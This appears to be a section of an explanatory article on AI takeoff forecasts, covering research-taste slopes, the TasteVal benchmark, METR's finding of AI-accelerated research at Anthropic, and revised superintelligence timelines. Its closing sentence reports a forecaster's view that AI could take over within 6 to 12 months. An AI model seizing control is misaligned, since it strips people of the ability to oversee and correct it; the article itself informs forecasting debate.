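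Perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could match a genius, but Davidson argues that this doesn't ruin the calculation. The forecast treats better researchers as extra copies and lets extra copies keep helping without limit. The second assumption is as unrealistic as the first, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel. They will cancel only if each standard deviation is worth the same above the human range as within it.

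Davidson's median settings imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research four times as fast. As a check, he combined Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey with Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to go from a worse expert to a better one, which gave only 1.5 times. From the survey he had used 2.5, the gain from replacing a company's actual mix of researchers with its best. A commenter pointed out that he should have used 6.25, the gain from replacing a company of median researchers. The second comparison is the right one because an improved AI would replace every copy of the old AI. Davidson accepted the correction, and the result rose to 2.2 times.

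The remaining difference grows with each tenfold increase. After six, research would be about 4,100 times as fast at a factor of 4, but about 110 times as fast at 2.2, if nothing else held it back. Davidson concluded that he may have given too much weight to smarter AI. But he also noticed that, under his other assumptions, a factor of 2.2 would make doubling the number of copies of an AI better than doubling its training compute, which seemed wrong to him. Part of the difference comes from Greenblatt's assumption that developers use some of the gain for extra copies and speed. The commenter also thought 4 was still within a reasonable margin of error.

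### A slope twice as steep above the 99th percentile

All these forecasts would change if, above the 99th percentile of researchers, the same proportional increase in inputs brought an AI twice as many standard deviations of skill as it does below that point. The spread of human researchers and the milestones would stay the same.

| Forecast | Result | With a constant slope | With the slope doubled |
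|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Years of human work from the best researcher to a superintelligent one | 19 | 7 |
| AI Futures Model, if m is 0.8 and β is 1 | Time for each doubling of software efficiency, compared with the one before | 15% longer | 34% shorter |
| Greenblatt, SD version | SDs above the best human after a millionfold increase in effective compute | About 6 | About 13 |
| Greenblatt, rank version | Improvement in rank over the same increase | About 10^8 | About 10^16 |
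| Davidson, using the survey | Speed-up of research for each tenfold increase in effective compute | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |

In AI 2027, the step to a superintelligent researcher would take about six weeks instead of about four months. This would hardly change the scenario, because the forecast already included a very fast takeoff.

The AI Futures Model's forecast would change most, because doubling the slope can reverse even a fairly confident prediction, from a slowdown to an explosion. This would happen whenever m is between β/2 and β. In the example, if the first doubling of software efficiency took six months, all the later ones would fit into the following year, until progress reached the model's ceilings.

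Greenblatt's forecasts are nearly as sensitive, because his AI is already above the 99th percentile when the year begins. His method of timing AI's progress from median to best would be safer, because it would itself capture much of the steepening, predicting 7.5 SD where the true gain would be 9.6. Doubling the survey figure would bring it a little above Davidson's original factor of 4, so the uncertainty in his forecast is already almost as large as the effect of doubling the slope.

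The steep part might instead be in how ability turns into results, in which case it would apply to human researchers too. If the best researcher is still 3.7 times as good as the median, more of that lead must come from the top of the human range. A superintelligent researcher would then be only 3.9 SD above the best human instead of 6.2, and an AI gaining SDs at a steady rate would take about 60% as long to get from the best human's level to superintelligence. An AI that made more first discoveries after passing everyone else would not change these forecasts unless those discoveries also sped up AI research.

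### Measuring taste instead of assuming it

Until recently, the taste slope was mostly guesswork. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the first test to compare AI with human experts on the results of the experiments they choose, independent of their coding ability. An AI or a person designs experiments for eight AI research problems, and one separate AI writes the code in every run. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

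They define taste by computing time, so a researcher who reaches the expert's score in half the time has twice the expert's taste. On this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The final scores from the same runs show no such acceleration. The best models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, regardless of how long the models took to reach them. One likely reason for the difference is that results improve more and more slowly during a run, so a slightly better researcher can reach a given score much sooner. For example, if scores rose as the fifth root of computing time, raising a score by 15% would take twice the computing time.

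The faster measure is still the more relevant one for the AI Futures Model, because computing time limits how many experiments a company can run. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the model as an illustration, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the trend covers less than a year, and the eight problems have quick feedback and clear scores. The acceleration also began while the best models were well below the expert baseline, so reaching the level of the best humans didn't cause it.

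### Forecasts after November 2026

The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates earlier all year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used early TasteVal results to revise the taste settings. Lifland raised the slope by about 10% and the ratio of best to median researcher from 3.7 to 4. The new ratio puts a superintelligent researcher at 64 times the median.

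The largest change in forecasts followed METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

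Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher gave these results:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| AI's contribution to research per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
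| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The method based on Epoch AI's index bears most directly on the slope. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the index has recently multiplied AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the last. Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. AI's contribution to Anthropic's research grew very quickly, while its score on the company's version of the index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. This is evidence that research output is climbing more steeply than tested ability. But a company's output also accelerates when an AI of steadily rising skill replaces more of its staff, as in the earlier table, so the steeper climb is not yet evidence that something special happens at genius level.

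Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, and thinks it "could still go either way". He thinks the feedback from better AI to more research is much stronger than he had believed, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more computing power for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also objects that METR studied only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or business before it could beat experts in those fields, and METR's report has no evidence on how long that would take.

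The same doubt can apply within AI research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's model by splitting taste into two skills. The first is finding small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, which is fairly easy to check. The second is judging whether a better test score has any real value, which is much harder to check and so harder to train. In this version, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but in February 2029 if the second improves by only 0.5 SD.

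Other forecasters have moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.
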